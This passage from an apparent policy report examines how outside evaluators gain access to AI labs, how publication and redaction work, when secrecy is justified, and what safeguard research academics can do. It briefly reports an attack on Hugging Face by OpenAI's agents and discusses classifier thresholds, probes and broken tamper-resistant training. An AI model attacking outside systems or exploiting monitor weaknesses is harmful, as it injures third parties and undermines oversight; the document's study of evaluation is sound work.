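| Bounties and flaw reports | Company sets the rules, sometimes by invitation | Program's rules, which often allow disclosure |
| Government institutes | Government, but the company grants non-public access | Institute, within its agreement with the company |
| Contracted testers | Company | Contract can require the company's consent |
| Researcher access programs and fellowships | Company | Depends on the agreement |
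| Embedded evaluators | Company | Evaluator, with redactions or sometimes company approval |
| Open classifiers and benchmarks | Anyone can take part | Researcher |

Bounties are open to the most people, but participants attack the system from outside, and the company usually analyses the combined results. Government institutes such as AISI have found weaknesses in models before release, but they depend on companies for that access. Researcher access programs offer credits or deeper access to a model, though Longpre and colleagues complained in 2024 that some programs never told applicants they had been rejected and that personal connections seemed to help.

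Embedded evaluators work inside the company, which could remove several barriers. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed giving outside evaluators roughly the access of an employee, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. The first evaluator Anthropic named was Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic would pay for the work and already had a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

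In October, Anthropic gave six researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, laptops, office space and access to internal tools comparable to what its own risk assessors have. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's publications. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it considers the redactions justified. Evaluators in Anthropic's lowest tier, such as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, still need permission to publish.

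METR's record gives some reason to trust the arrangement. According to its *Featured Research*, METR takes no payment for evaluations, although companies supply access and computing credits. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, published before METR had employee-level access, concluded that Anthropic's report on the risks of automated research didn't adequately support its own conclusion.

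OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. Apollo's team of six will work at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. In the newsletter thezvi, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that these short projects deliver much less than Altman promised. None of the projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

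These arrangements also do little to help outsiders study safeguards against misuse by customers. OpenAI's first assessments cover alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. METR's access at Anthropic excludes customer data, so METR can hardly measure how many misusers the account monitoring misses. Its access also excludes details of model architecture, which an evaluator might need to examine a probe that reads the model's activations.

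### Results that nobody can publish in full

METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows how much outside researchers can depend on a company's cooperation. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, says that a planned two-day visit to OpenAI grew to six days over three visits. The investigators received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. OpenAI then redacted non-public information from their report.

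METR and Redwood stood by their findings and said the edits had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. But they acknowledged that their worry about discouraging other developers from inviting evaluators after an incident had influenced how they wrote and redacted the report. An evaluator that depends on future invitations may soften its criticism even if the company has no veto.

Employees who talk to evaluators may face risks too. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a repost of a CNBC report, says that OpenAI fired three employees in October for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Two of them believed they were fired for communicating with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Either way, the remaining staff may become more cautious about what they tell evaluators.

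*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a different safe harbour, for companies. A company that discovers a violation through systematic auditing, reports it promptly and fixes it could receive a lower penalty or none, except in serious or bad-faith cases. This might make companies less afraid of what an auditor will find, though the law would have to keep them from using an audit to excuse a failure they already knew about.

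### When secrecy is justified

Companies have good reasons to keep some information private. Attackers could use a classifier's threshold or training examples to find requests it misses. Conversation logs contain customers' private work. Details of training and computing could help competitors, and Reuters reports that the companies worry about evaluators taking them to rivals. Possible precautions include having an employee observe the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once.

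These reasons support withholding raw logs, exact thresholds and attacks that still work. They are much weaker for summary statistics such as a detection rate or the median time to a ban. A very poor detection rate might encourage some attackers, but a provider could report it to a government institute first and publish it after fixing the problem. Disclosure is harder when the evidence for a conclusion is itself a trade secret. In that case, an evaluator with full access can publish the conclusion and explain what it had to leave out. This is better than a company's unsupported assurance, but readers still have to trust the evaluator.

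### Whether to invest in research that outsiders can check

Outsiders can study deeper safety training more easily, because anyone with enough computing power can test a method on an open-weight model. After Tamirisa and colleagues published TAR, other teams attacked it and soon found serious weaknesses. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the company's comparison of four classifier systems in the same way. Open testing corrects mistakes, lets more people contribute and makes it harder for developers to exaggerate a success.

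This advantage shouldn't decide the question for everyone. A method can be easy to study and still not work, as the history of tamper-resistant training suggests. Results from small open models may not apply to the leading hosted models, and outsiders can't access the base models or token probabilities of those either. Limited access to external safeguards also isn't evidence that they work badly.

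The access problem gives a provider little reason to spend less on external safeguards, because it has the logs and can test its own systems. The problem should matter considerably to a university or a foundation that funds academics. If two projects look equally promising, the one that others can reproduce is the better investment. A funder that favours external safeguards can still choose projects that need no private data, or make access to production systems a condition of the grant.

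### What academics can do now

Several kinds of useful work need little or no help from a provider:

- Measure false positives with harmless requests from particular professions. If the true rate is 5%, estimating it to within a fifth of its value takes about 1,800 requests. At 0.05%, it takes about 190,000. Researchers should ask for permission first, because an account with dozens of flags will look suspicious even if every request is harmless.
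- Send the same harmless requests every month and publish the results with dates. A sudden rise in refusals or visible fallbacks would reveal a change that the provider hadn't announced, though not which component had changed.
- Build complete sets of safeguards around open-weight models and switch the layers on and off. This would show how often safety training, probes and classifiers fail on the same attacks, which a single success rate hides.
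- Develop the multi-point defences that Davies and colleagues recommend, and let other teams attack them with full knowledge of how they work.
- Test each result on several models of different sizes and families. If a probe works on only one model, a provider has little reason to expect that it will work on its own.
- Write measurement software that a provider can run on its private logs. The provider would release only totals, such as the overlap between two detection methods, and an embedded evaluator could check that it had run the software correctly.
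- Use court records and past cases to estimate how long real attackers persist after they fail, which a provider's own tests can't measure.
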